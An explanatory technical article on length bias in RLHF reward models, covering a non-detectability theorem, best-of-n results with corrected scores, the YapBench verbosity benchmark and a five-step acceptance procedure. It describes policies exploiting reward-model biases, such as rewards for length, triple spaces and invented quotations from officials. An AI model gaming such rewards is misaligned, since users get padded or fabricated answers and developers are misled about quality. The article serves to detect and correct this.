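A test set contains fixed responses, while training changes which responses the policy writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this difference can make a failure impossible to detect from the test set, even for an auditor who knows the true quality of every response in it.

The proof varies the reference model while keeping the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed. Length and quality are uncorrelated in the test set. The reward model has a length bonus of 1, which the correction removes, and β is 1. When the reference model's longer responses tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality, the correction raises the trained policy's quality by 0.5. When the correlation is +0.5, the correction lowers quality by 0.5. Every statistic on the test set is identical in the two cases.

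The theorem shows that a test set can mislead, but not how often. One study cited in the paper trained ten reward models and compared their RewardBench accuracy with the quality of the policies they produced. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy on fixed pairs helps predict policy quality but is far from sufficient.

If the test responses come from the reference model, an auditor can in principle avoid drawing fresh samples by weighting each response by e^(score / β) to imitate the trained policy. But with β at 0.04, a response that scores 0.5 points higher than another gets about 268,000 times the weight, so a handful of responses would determine the result. The sample may also miss the responses that would get the most weight.

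The locally weighted regression nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, but it did not consistently improve the answers that reward models picked. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers, using original and corrected scores. For two models, the corrected picks lost to the original ones, with length-controlled win rates of 48.7% and 48.2%. Two others gained slightly and one was unchanged. On maths problems, the share of the AllenAI model's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers did not measure other surface features here, so these losses could come from over-correction or substitution.

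Best-of-n sampling takes little compute to find responses that the corrected scores favour, but it can only choose among answers the starting model already writes. A short training run can move the model beyond those answers, though the result also depends on the spread of the scores. If a correction halves every score gap, accuracy stays the same, but a policy trained with the same KL coefficient β behaves as if β had doubled and stays closer to the reference model. Its answers may then be shorter because it learned less. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction helps reveal this effect, although GRPO largely removes it by rescaling rewards.

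### YapBench as an outside measure

Average length doesn't show whether answers are longer than they need to be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. The prompts are 60 unclear or nearly empty messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code.

The researchers set the needed length by writing a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt. They cut each answer to the shortest version that was still correct and clear, and rewrote or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. For an unclear message, the minimal answer is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgment. The score for a response is

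excess length = max(0, response length − minimal answer length)

in characters, not counting Markdown symbols. The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its excess is 12. The overall index averages the median excess of the three categories.

In January 2026, the least wordy of 76 language models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with an index of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21.

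YapBench can show whether a length correction made a policy less wordy on simple requests, but not whether the policy became too terse. The benchmark doesn't check correctness, and any response shorter than the minimal answer, even an empty one, gets a perfect score of zero. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that call for detail as a control. Until then, a developer needs to supply such prompts separately. Some of the overall scores are also imprecise (one top-ten model had 66 ± 41), so it is better to compare a policy's excess length on each prompt before and after the correction than to compare its overall scores.

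### An acceptance procedure

These checks compare the original and corrected reward models on the same data, none of which the developer used to fit the correction.

1. Measure accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right. It should rise if the original model favoured length. With 400 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 2.5 points.

2. Measure accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right. A moderate fall is normal, but the average of the two accuracies should not fall. Leaving out this check hides over-correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that Kim and colleagues' length-controlled accuracy counts only pairs where people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would get a perfect score.

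3. Test prompts that state a length. Take a short and a long answer to the same question, and score both after adding "in one sentence" to the prompt and again after adding "in at least 300 words". The preferred answer should change with the instruction. Suppose the original model favours the short answer by 0.2 points in the first case and the long one by 1.5 in the second. If the long answer has 400 more tokens, subtracting 0.5 points per 100 tokens takes 2.0 points from it, and the short answer wins both times. That correction fails.

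4. Compare other surface features before and after. Generate fresh responses by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with both versions of the scores and preferably with two unrelated starting models. Record length, headings, lists, bold text, hedging, stated confidence, agreement with the user and refusals, along with accuracy on free-form factual questions. YapBench fits here too. A change in any feature is a reason to read the responses, since fewer headings may be an improvement. No list of features is complete: a separate audit of the Skywork model used in the GRPO experiment found that it rewarded triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

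5. Ask people to compare a sample of answers from the two policies without knowing which is which. The sample should include prompts that need detail as well as prompts that need a word or two, with results reported separately. With 200 comparisons and no ties, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a win rate of 53% is not evidence of improvement. An LLM judge can extend the test to more prompts once its verdicts agree with people's on this sample, but if it shares the reward model's biases, it may approve the very answers that the correction should have prevented.
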